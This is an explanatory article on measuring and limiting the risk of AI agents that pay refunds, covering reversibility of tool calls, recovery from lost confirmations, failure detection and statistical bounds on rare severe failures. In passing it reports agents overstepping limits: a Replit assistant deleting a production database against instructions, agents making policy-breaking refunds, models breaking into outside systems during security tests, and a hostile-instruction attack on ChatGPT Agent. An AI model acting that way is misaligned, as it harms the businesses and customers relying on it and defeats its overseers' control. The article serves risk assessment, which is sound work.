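On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13), but the gain disappeared when Hathidara included the whole run. The agent's success rate also rose, from 15% to 26%, so its forecasts may have improved partly because its behaviour changed. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed a small gain in overall AUROC on ALFWorld, from 0.70 to 0.73.

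Even the better recognition of tasks made little difference to the choice of which to attempt. Before training, the ALFWorld agent's success rate rose from 20% to 36% if it attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps. After training, the success rate on the half chosen this way was 35% to 36%. The untrained agent could already sort the tasks after a few steps, and training mainly let it do so sooner. Sorting sooner would matter to the retailer if the agent made the payment in the first few steps of a refund. If it only read the order and the policy in those steps, the manager could let it take them and then ask for its confidence.

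## Whether mistakes can be undone and whether agents recover from them

However well the retailer measures its agent's confidence, some wrong refunds will go out unchecked. How much harm they do depends partly on three properties that the word "undo" tends to blur together:

- An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects.
- A state is recoverable if some way of continuing from it still leads to the right outcome.
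- An agent has recovery ability if it finds that way and follows it without causing new damage.

Suppose the agent makes these four mistakes:

| Mistake | Can anyone undo the action? | Can the job still end well? | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes a customer's photos of a cracked kettle, and a backup exists | Yes, if the backup is complete and someone may restore it | Yes | Notice the gap and restore the photos |
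| It emails the customer the wrong refund amount | No, the customer may have read it | Usually, with a correction | Send one correction and pay the right amount |
| It pays a 40-euro refund twice | Only with help from the customer or the bank | Only if the money comes back | Check the payment records, stop paying and ask for the money |
| It restores an old copy of the returns policy and erases a colleague's later edits | Only if someone saved the later version | Yes, if the edits survive somewhere | Bring back the colleague's edits as well as removing its own |

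The email can't be unsent, but the customer can still get the right refund, so an irreversible action has left a recoverable state. The deleted photos can be restored, but an agent that doesn't notice they are missing will decide the claim without them. In the last case, the policy document is exactly as it was before the agent first changed it, so a test comparing the two versions would pass even though a colleague's work is missing.

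### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's tool calls into five classes. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the retailer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading an order |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing an internal note after saving the old text |
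| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ordering a replacement kettle that the warehouse will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Paying the wrong customer, who has to agree to return the money |
| R4, irreversible | No action is enough | Emailing one customer's address to another |

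Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without help from another person.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The internal note can meet all three conditions. It fails the second if the agent is allowed to add notes but not edit them, no matter how good the records are. A changed delivery address fails the third once the courier has driven there.

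A call takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The class can also depend on the set-up. Overwriting a file may be irreversible in one company but restorable in another, where the harness saves a copy and confirms the save before each edit. If the save fails, the call goes back to its original class. The software that assigns the classes doesn't make the copies, so the accuracy of an R1 label depends on the backup system working.

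The classes describe calls that work as requested, so they don't cover tools that malfunction. They also leave out severity. An email with a misspelt name is R4 but harmless, while deleting the price list could be R1 and still lose the business a morning's orders.

### Disagreement about the labels

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4. The classifications are draft judgements, made with help from AI, about what the tools can do.

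Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools (51%). Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than their draft labels and 6 as more reversible. An AI system had proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi approved 139 of them in batches. The review was therefore not independent, and the 51% match does not estimate the labels' accuracy.

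The disagreement is still informative because it affected the restorable class so strongly. The sample included all 31 tools the draft had placed in R1, but the review placed only two tools there. The disagreement came partly from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the company using the tool, so the retailer can't settle them by reading a label. Its manager has to find out whether the courier's system picks up an address change in seconds or overnight.

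Tools that use the protocol can already carry simpler hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi converted those hints into their own classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools. No hint corresponds to R2, so the manager couldn't learn from the hints that she could cancel an order for a small fee. In another check, the software gave the expected class in all 738 test cases, but the expected answers came from the same rules that the software applies, so the test can find programming errors but not wrong judgements about reversibility.

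### When a restore erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo methods work. For files, they had an agent's edit followed in some cases by a second person's edit, then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. All four of their test files gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
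|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

If the file stays as it is, a person has to deal with the mistake, which is slower than restoring the copy but doesn't destroy anyone's work.

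Databases have the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but destroyed the new row. When the agent had changed a value, the database's rollback command did nothing because the change was already committed. Saving the old value beforehand made it possible to restore it, and a condition on the restoring write prevented it from overwriting anyone's later change.

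The tests with Git, the version-control system most programmers use, exposed an error in the draft labels. The registry lists saving a commit (a recorded set of changes) as restorable. After an ordinary commit, the standard undo command did restore everything the researchers measured. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had added another commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

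Even closing a browser tab could not always be undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Differences in how the researchers ran the browsers may partly explain these results. A retailer whose staff write replies in a web form can't assume that an agent can safely close a tab.

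Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results show that an undo method can fail but not how often it does. The tests used small local files and databases. Edits also came one at a time, so the tests didn't cover a colleague saving a change while the restore is running.

### Testing an agent with and without a fault

A reversible action helps only if the agent, or someone else, deals with the problem properly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests this for faults in an agent's tools. Its main test uses a lost acknowledgement, in which the agent requests a payment, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error. If it resends the request, the customer gets the money twice.

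The test works in pairs:

1. The agent attempts a task with no fault. This is the control run.
2. It attempts the same task from the same starting state and random seed, but the harness hides the confirmation of a change that has already happened.
3. One grader checks the final state, and another reads a log of every change that reached the outside system. A run with a duplicate change fails.
4. The researchers calculate how often the run with the fault succeeds among pairs whose control run succeeded. They call this conditional recovery.

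The control run is needed because an agent may fail a task it would have failed anyway. Suppose the retailer's agent settles 80 of 100 claims normally, and 36 of the same 100 when the confirmation goes missing. If all 36 are among the 80 it can settle normally, its conditional recovery rate is 36/80, or 45%. Without the control run, the rate would appear to be 36%.

The calculation assumes that a successful control run shows the agent can do the task. An agent that succeeds on a random 80% of runs would pass only 80% of its second runs even if the fault were harmless, and conditional recovery would count the other 20% as failures caused by the fault. Using the same seed for both runs reduces this problem. For commercial models that don't allow exact repeats, a tester could run the control twice and use the agreement between the two runs as the baseline.

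In their main experiment, Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a database change. They used two harnesses, three recovery methods and 20 seeds, which gave 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one control run and one run with a fault. The agents succeeded in 2,406 control runs (83.5%) and 1,124 runs with a fault (39.0%). Conditional recovery, the number of successes with a fault divided by the number of control successes, was 46.7%.

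### Simple retry and idempotency keys

The most basic recovery method was to resend a failed request up to three times. It duplicated an outside effect in 512 of 960 runs, or 53.3%. That average combines very different tasks:

- Five tasks used systems with no protection against repeats, and retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 runs.
- The renewal and the wire transfer together had 76 duplicates in 160 runs.
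- A storage task that neither model ever completed had 36 in 80.
- The other four tasks had none.

Some of those four were safe because of the kind of change involved. Setting a switch to "on" twice has the same result as setting it once, and a database that requires unique names will reject a second table with the same name. But adding 40 euros to a customer's balance twice adds 80 euros.

An idempotency key lets an agent retry a payment without paying twice. The agent's software attaches a label to the request, and the payment system records which labels it has already handled. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the first result instead of making another payment. With keys, conditional recovery rose from 40% to 100% on the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% on the wire transfer.

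Keys work only if the receiving system checks them, and only three of the 12 did. Across all tasks, keys raised conditional recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%. The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0 to 24 points, because there are only 12 tasks, however often each is repeated.

Sah and colleagues also tried a method that kept a local log of the agent's requests, and it did about as well as simple retry (43.9%). Such a log can record that the agent asked for a payment, but not whether the bank made it. They gave this method no way to query the outside system, so the result isn't evidence against methods that combine a log with such queries.

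The retailer needs to decide what its keys contain. UndoBench builds them from the task, the tool and the details of the request, and assumes that an identical request within a task is a repeat. If a customer returns two identical cracked kettles in one claim, the system would treat the second 40-euro refund as a repeat and withhold it. If the key instead includes the agent's written reason for the refund, a slight change in wording on a retry would produce a new key and a second payment. A key based on the individual item being returned avoids both problems.

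### When the fault happens matters more than which model it hits

Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, because the poor results may have been due to using small models. Normal success was similar, at 79.2%, but conditional recovery with simple retry was only 21.5%, and 58.4% of runs produced a duplicate. The test had only 12 tasks, so this is weak evidence that the commercial models are worse at recovery, but there is no sign that they are better.

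The timing of the fault made a much larger difference. With the same commercial models, tasks and retry rule, conditional recovery was 78.4% when the connection failed before the change and 21.5% when it failed afterwards. The 95% interval for this 57-point gap is 28 to 85 points, which is well above zero even with so few tasks.

On four of the tasks, the researchers could also interrupt the change halfway, for example after the first part of an upload. They added a method that checks whether the change has happened before deciding whether to retry.

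| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Retrying a half-finished change never worked. When the agent checked first, it always recovered in one of the four tasks but never in the other three. In one failed task, the interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. In another, the check couldn't detect the unfinished upload, so the agent started a duplicate. An agent therefore needs a way to see what happened and permission to clean up what the interrupted change left.

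In a separate test with the small models, checking first brought conditional recovery to 100% on all 11 tasks that they could do. On seven of those tasks the agent had no way to check, so it didn't retry. That was always right in this test because the change had always gone through. Outside a test, a missing confirmation can also mean that the payment never started, and an agent that always assumes success would leave the customer with nothing.

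The largest improvement came from changing the outside systems. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 systems check idempotency keys, the commercial models' conditional recovery rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 runs. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool. The retailer may therefore gain more from asking its payment provider about idempotency keys than from buying a better model.

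### Why agents looked better in the Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults into agents' tools, and most of the models they tested succeeded nearly as often as usual. This test and UndoBench measure different things, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

In the Princeton test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a time-out or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, the harness then retried the call by itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An error reached the agent only if all three retries failed:

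0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About 2.1% of calls returned an error. In a run with ten calls, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or 19%. Even an agent that failed every run that contained an error would keep about 81% of its normal success rate, so a score close to 100% is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems.

More importantly, a call that ended in an error had never run, so the agent could send it again without duplicating a payment. This resembles the UndoBench cases where the fault occurred before the change, in which simple retry also did well. Many tasks in GAIA, one of the two Princeton benchmarks, only involve finding information, and repeating a search does no harm.

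The scoring also differs. The Princeton score compares success rates over all runs, including those in which no error reached the agent, while UndoBench puts a fault in every test run and counts duplicate effects. Model size is a less likely explanation, since UndoBench's commercial models also did well when the fault came before the change and badly when it came after. To interpret a claim that an agent is "robust to tool faults", a reader needs to know whether the test included a change that went through without a confirmation.

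### Could someone have saved the failed runs?

Both tests inject faults from outside, but an agent can also put its goal out of reach by its own mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the moment when this happens by replaying failed runs:

1. Start with a fresh database and repeat the agent's actions up to a chosen step.
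2. Apply the changes that remain in the reference solution.
3. Compare the result with the correct final database. If they match, the goal was still within reach at that step.
4. Repeat this for every step. If the answer changes from yes to no, the agent has passed a point of no return.

In a replay of 596 failures by a Llama 3.1 8B agent on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, only 66 (11.1%) had a point of no return, after which the correct solution was impossible. In the other 530, the correct solution was still possible, but the agent lacked the ability to recover and left the work unfinished, often by handing the customer to a person.

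The share varies widely. With the same agent, it was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the shop tasks. In a comparison of five agents, it ranged from 0% to 35.3% on the airline tasks. For GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark, it was 63.3% on shop tasks and 87.4% on telecom support tasks. Part of the difference could be that an agent that gives up early leaves the database intact, while one that keeps trying may do more damage when it fails. But the benchmark and its scoring changed along with the agent.

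The paper defines these percentages as the share of failures in which the goal became unreachable, although its column label, "% recov.", suggests recoverable failures. A high figure such as 87.4% therefore means that most of the failures could not be recovered from. The τ-bench counts fit that definition, but the figure for a coding agent, 7.6% of 198 failures, does not. In the appendix, the same test located a decisive step in 120 of those runs (61%), and a looser test classified 52.4% of the failures as unrecoverable. It is unclear what the 7.6% counts, so it shouldn't be used as evidence that coding mistakes are usually easy to repair.

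The method can also label as unreachable a state that can still be reached. It tries only the reference solution, whereas a capable agent might first cancel its wrong booking and then make the right one. The method relies on τ-bench's answer keys, which contain mistakes, so an agent that correctly follows the airline's policy could appear to have ruined a run.

The retailer can still use the distinction. If most of its agent's failures are unfinished claims, staff mainly need a clear handover and time to complete them. If the agent often pays the wrong person before it fails, completing the claim won't recover the money.

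### Measuring detection, restoration and loss

A manager can collect three numbers about what happens after a mistake:

- Time to detection runs from the mistake to the moment when a person or program notices it.
- Restoration success is the share of practice mistakes that staff or the agent put right within a set time, without erasing later work.
- Residual loss is whatever remains after the repair, such as unrecovered money, missing data and staff hours.

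Detection comes first because mistakes become harder to undo as colleagues add edits, customers spend refunds and old versions are deleted. Many failures give no warning. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that combines a model's internal activity, tool errors and the text of the run. At a setting that flags 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures. If 50 of the retailer's 1,000 contacts fail, this detector would flag about 32 of them along with 95 successful ones, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be for actual failures.

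In the test, another language model did no better than guessing when asked whether each run had succeeded. Success depended on the database, but the model saw only the conversation, which can end as politely in a failed run as in a successful one. For double refunds, a simple daily comparison of payments with claims would probably be more reliable than either method.

To measure restoration, someone plants a known mistake in a copy of the system and times the response. Suppose the retailer runs 20 of these drills. Staff notice 16 of the mistakes within a day and repair all 16, but two of the repairs don't count because they erase a colleague's later work. Restoration success is 14/20, or 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Dividing by the 16 mistakes that staff noticed would give 88%, but that would measure only the repair procedure, not the retailer's overall protection. An average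 time to detection would also leave out the four mistakes that nobody found, so it is better to report that staff noticed 80% within a day.

Residual loss should be recorded separately, since a repair can be counted as successful and still be expensive. If the agent pays ten 40-euro refunds twice and seven customers return the extra payment, the retailer has lost 120 euros. If staff also spent two hours on the repair at 30 euros an hour, the residual loss is 180 euros.

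A drill should use the permissions that people and agents have in normal work. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. After such a deletion, the damage depends on whether there is a complete copy that the agent couldn't also delete, and whether anyone can restore it. If an administrator restores the database during a drill, that doesn't show that the night-shift staff could do so with their own permissions.

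If an agent keeps a memory between sessions, people also need to check whether errors in that memory can be undone. If the retailer's agent has wrongly noted that gift-card refunds don't need a receipt, reversing one wrong refund leaves the note in place, and it can cause another. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists recoverability as one of six properties of such an agent's stored information, meaning whether people can roll back both a bad entry and the decisions that followed from it. Research in the 435 works it surveyed concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

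Restoring the agent itself to a saved state can also make it repeat actions. If the state was saved before a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what a restored agent may repeat.

The retailer can build its own version of the lost-acknowledgement test. On a copy of the payment system, an engineer lets a refund go through, hides the confirmation and then checks that exactly one payment was made. She should repeat the test with the connection failing before the payment, and again with it failing halfway through a refund that also updates the stock records. She should also test every payment route, such as cards, gift cards and vouchers, before running many tests on any one of them. In UndoBench's main experiment, simple retry either always worked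 or never worked on eight of the 11 tasks that the agents could do, so 60 successful tests with card refunds would be little evidence that gift card refunds work.

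## Why a general pass rate does not settle safety for a particular workflow

A vendor tells the retailer's manager that its agent passes 95% of the tasks on a customer-service benchmark, and she concludes that the agent can safely pay refunds on its own. Her conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks match the retailer's.
2. A pass means that the agent did nothing unacceptable along the way.
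3. The retailer runs the same system that the vendor tested.
4. Failures don't fall mainly on the cases where they cost most, and nobody can provoke them on purpose.
5. The vendor made enough runs to put a limit on severe failures.
6. The retailer can bear the losses that remain.

All six may hold for an agent that sorts incoming email into folders, because staff can move a misfiled message in seconds, but each one needs evidence for an agent that handles refunds.

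### Do the benchmark's tasks match the work?

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models on 555 simulated tasks from nine kinds of business work, including retail, travel and customer support. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on 83.6% of them. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56%. Every model did worse there than it did overall, so its overall rate would have been too optimistic a forecast of its support work. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, succeeded on 64% of all tasks, but on 81% of retail tasks and only 32% of support tasks.

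The ranking also changed. Muse Glimmer 30B came 12th overall but first in customer support, where it succeeded on 68% of 125 tasks. Each model attempted each task once in this comparison, so that figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and its first place could be due to luck.

If a vendor reports success rates by task class, the manager can reweight them to match her own traffic, but she still won't have a rate for work that the benchmark leaves out. For example, if no benchmark task involves judging a courier's photo of a parcel on a doorstep, no weighting will show how well an agent does that.

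### What a pass can hide

In one of the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks, an agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it passed the checks on its actions and their order. Only a check of the final records exposed the mistake, by showing that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that grading the reply alone would have raised the measured success rates of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

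Checking the final records still misses forbidden steps that leave no trace there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the company's policy. Under their stricter standard, a run succeeded only if the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

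| Model | Retail, ordinary | Retail, strict | Airline, ordinary | Airline, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the ordinary successes failed at least one condition. A shop that chose between Kimi and Mistral by the ordinary retail score would have picked the one that broke the conditions more often.

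Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 94%. This is good evidence that few of the rejections were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

Many of these violations may have little to do with safety, because under the strict standard an unanswered question counts as much as an unauthorised payment. In the published breakdown for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, 35% of the violations in successful runs were actions that broke the policy. That comes to about 13 violations in some 120 successful runs, or roughly one in nine. Some of those runs may have had to break the policy to pass, since τ-bench's faulty answer keys include a $150 certificate that the airline's policy forbids. This narrower figure is less than half the headline one, but it is still too high for an agent that handles money unsupervised.

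An agent can fail a run without doing anything forbidden. On the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. About a quarter of the failures therefore included a forbidden act. In the rest, the agent broke no prohibition but did the job wrongly or left it unfinished. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

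### Rule violations in the Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench transcripts for breaches, which included exposing other customers' data and making exceptions under pressure. In one of their examples, an agent changes a booking for a caller who volunteers the booking number, without verifying the caller's identity. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but a stranger who guessed a booking number could exploit the same shortcut.

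Their safety score combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and severe violations were rare. But every model's most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for a retailer that wants an agent to pay refunds.

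Agents with similar success rates sometimes differed in how often they broke rules. On Princeton's leaderboard, one agent succeeded on 79% of tasks and broke a rule in 6% of runs, while another succeeded on 80% and broke a rule in 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of runs has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, that harm would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. The researchers recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores.

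Even the separate safety score can be misleading. An agent with minor violations in 8% of runs scores 0.98, which is lower than the score of the agent that does serious harm in 1%. The scale counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas a misdirected payment of 5,000 euros costs 2,500 times as much as a 2-euro correction. Pan and colleagues say that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The manager should therefore ask for a list of the severe violations as well as the score.

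### Is the tested system the one in use?

A different harness can change an agent's success rate, and different permissions can change what harm it can do. Even testers sometimes misjudge those permissions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own security tests, after a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. Similarly, if a vendor tested an agent with a refund limit of 100 euros and a retailer's engineer forgets to set one, the vendor's results don't cover a 900-euro refund.

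Some changes leave the old evidence valid. If the engineer removes the agent's access to the payment system, the agent can no longer pay the wrong customer, although it may complete fewer claims. New wording in the greeting probably matters less than a new rule for gift cards. But small edits can have unexpected effects, so a short retest is safer than assuming the old results still hold.

### The same pass rate with very different losses

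Suppose two companies each give the same agent 10,000 jobs, and it succeeds on 95% of them at both. At the first company, the agent labels support tickets, and staff catch all 500 failures and fix them for $2 each. At the second, it pays invoices. Staff catch 490 of the failures and fix them for $2 each, but the other ten each send $5,000 to the wrong account, and the company never recovers the money.

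First company: 500 × $2 = $1,000

Second company: 490 × $2 + 10 × $5,000 = $50,980

The average loss per job is 10 cents at the first company and $5.10 at the second, where 2% of the failures cause 98% of the loss.

A higher pass rate might barely reduce the second company's loss. If a new version succeeds on 99% of the jobs but still misdirects ten payments, the loss is $50,180, less than 2% lower than before. A more cautious version might succeed on only 90% because it hands every doubtful payment to a person. If each handover costs $2 and no payment goes astray, the loss is $2,000, the smallest of the three even though this version has the lowest pass rate.

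To compare agents in this way, the company needs the probability and the cost of each kind of failure:

expected loss = number of jobs × sum of (probability of each kind of failure × its cost)

At the retailer, disputed refunds are the hardest cases and among the most expensive to get wrong, so a manager who assumes failures are spread evenly will underestimate her losses.

### People who look for the agent's weak points

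Benchmark tasks are chosen without regard to who would profit from a failure. Suppose one wording in 1,000 persuades the agent to refund an order that nobody returned. Honest customers will rarely use that wording, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate would be 0.1% in the test but could approach 100% among fraudsters.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by US government testers that combined conventional security flaws with hostile instructions to ChatGPT Agent and worked about half the time. Rabanser and colleagues' tests don't cover attacks, so their safety scores provide no evidence about attacks like this one.

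A vendor can test for attacks separately, and a good result is useful, but it covers only the attacks that one team tried. Later attackers can study the agent and adapt. Limiting the amount the agent can refund protects more dependably, because it restricts what each successful attack can gain.

### How many clean runs a bound needs

Because severe failures are rare, a test may contain none at all. If the chance of a severe failure on each run is q, the chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of q at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

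(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 1%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean runs. The table shows the bound for the company that pays invoices.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on severe failures | Severe failures in 10,000 jobs at that rate | Cost at $5,000 each |
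|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | $4,750,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $500,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $5,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But the company couldn't use 300 clean runs to rule out a loss of half a million dollars. In the example, its agent misdirected one payment in 1,000, and an agent with that failure rate would complete 300 runs without a severe failure about 74% of the time.

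If one severe failure occurs in the test, the number of runs the company needs to establish a rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. The company can't discard the failed run, fix that case and count the other runs as a clean test, because the fix has changed the system and the failure showed that such mistakes happen.

Most benchmarks are too small to show that severe failures are rare enough for a particular workflow. Even if an agent attempted all 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench without a severe failure, the upper bound on its severe failure rate would be about 0.5%. At that rate, the company could still misdirect about 50 payments in 10,000.

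### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw from the work the agent will do, with the same chance of a severe failure. Running 30 claims ten times each violates that assumption. If the agent has a severe failure either every time or never on a given claim, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Failures can also cluster across different tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in its own cyber-security tests, spread over ten of 122 runs (AISI, 2026). Most of them came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Without that activity, the tests would have recorded few such actions, so it is hard to estimate from 122 runs how often such behaviour will occur.

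Self-driving cars provide a longer record. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California left autonomous mode each month, allowing for mileage and a trend over time. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much, while Cruise's and Zoox's varied roughly as expected. After the researchers allowed for the extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer statistically significant.

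The retailer should expect some errors to cluster. If someone uploads an outdated returns policy on a Monday, the agent may mishandle every gift-card refund until someone notices. Three thousand test runs on the previous Friday would not reveal that risk. The manager can make her test runs less dependent on one another by spreading them over many claims, customers and days, but she cannot measure the effect of a condition that never arises in the test, however many runs she does.

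### The limits of testing and the use of prior evidence

Engineers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software for systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be fewer than one failure per billion hours. By the rule above, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to support that target, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

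Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers cannot solve this problem by building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. That calculation assumes the versions fail independently, but experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Establishing independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing. A retailer that uses three agents to check each refund has the same difficulty, because the agents may share a misunderstanding.

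Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how far other evidence could fill the gap. They show that someone who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, and then sees a system work for a certain time without failing, should expect only about an even chance that it will work for the same time again. The same holds for runs. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance that m more runs are clean after n clean ones is

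(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the chance of another 300 is 301/601, or about 50%.

Evidence from outside the test can improve on this, but it has to be strong. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a flaw that causes a severe failure in one run in 100. If it has the flaw, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. After a clean test, the probability that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 0.049/1.049, or 4.7%. If the flaw would cause a failure only once in 10,000 runs, the same clean test lowers the probability from 50% to 49.3%. For flaws that rare, almost all her confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that the evidence engineers usually have, such as good design methods or experience with earlier products, is too weak to show that software is extremely reliable.

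The retailer's target is far less demanding than an aircraft's. At 20 cents a run, 3,000 tests would cost 600 euros. Prior evidence can also reduce the number of runs if it shows where severe failures are possible. Suppose the harness lets the agent pay more than 200 euros only on one class of disputed refund, which makes up 2% of contacts, and the manager counts only mistakes above 200 euros as severe. If the agent handles 60 such refunds in testing without a severe failure, the upper bound on its severe failure rate is about 5% for that class and 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.1%, across all contacts.

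Running 3,000 ordinary tests would give the same bound, because about 60 of them would involve those refunds and the other 2,940 would add nothing to what the payment limit already guarantees. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where severe failures are most likely, because random tests may rarely reach them. The calculation assumes that the payment limit works, so the engineer has to test the limit too.

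### Which losses are tolerable

Whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and whether they can survive the worst case. One $50,000 loss per 10,000 jobs has the same expected cost as ten $5,000 losses. A large company can absorb a $50,000 loss, but a small shop might close. If these $50,000 losses occur independently at that average rate, 37% of companies will have none in their first 10,000 jobs and may conclude that their agent is safe. Some harms also have no agreed price, such as releasing a customer's address to someone who has threatened her.

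An agent that does more on its own should face a stricter test. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable without supervision.

People make severe mistakes too, which is a good reason not to demand that an agent make none. If the company's clerks misdirect 15 payments in 10,000 and the agent misdirects ten, keeping the clerks costs more. This comparison requires a count of the clerks' mistakes on the same kinds of payment, which the company may never have made. It should also account for mistakes that happen together. A clerk who misreads a rule gets his own cases wrong, while an agent that misreads it may get every case wrong until someone intervenes. The agent can therefore have a higher risk of very large losses in a single week,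 even if its average losses are the same as the clerks'.

### What general pass rates are good for

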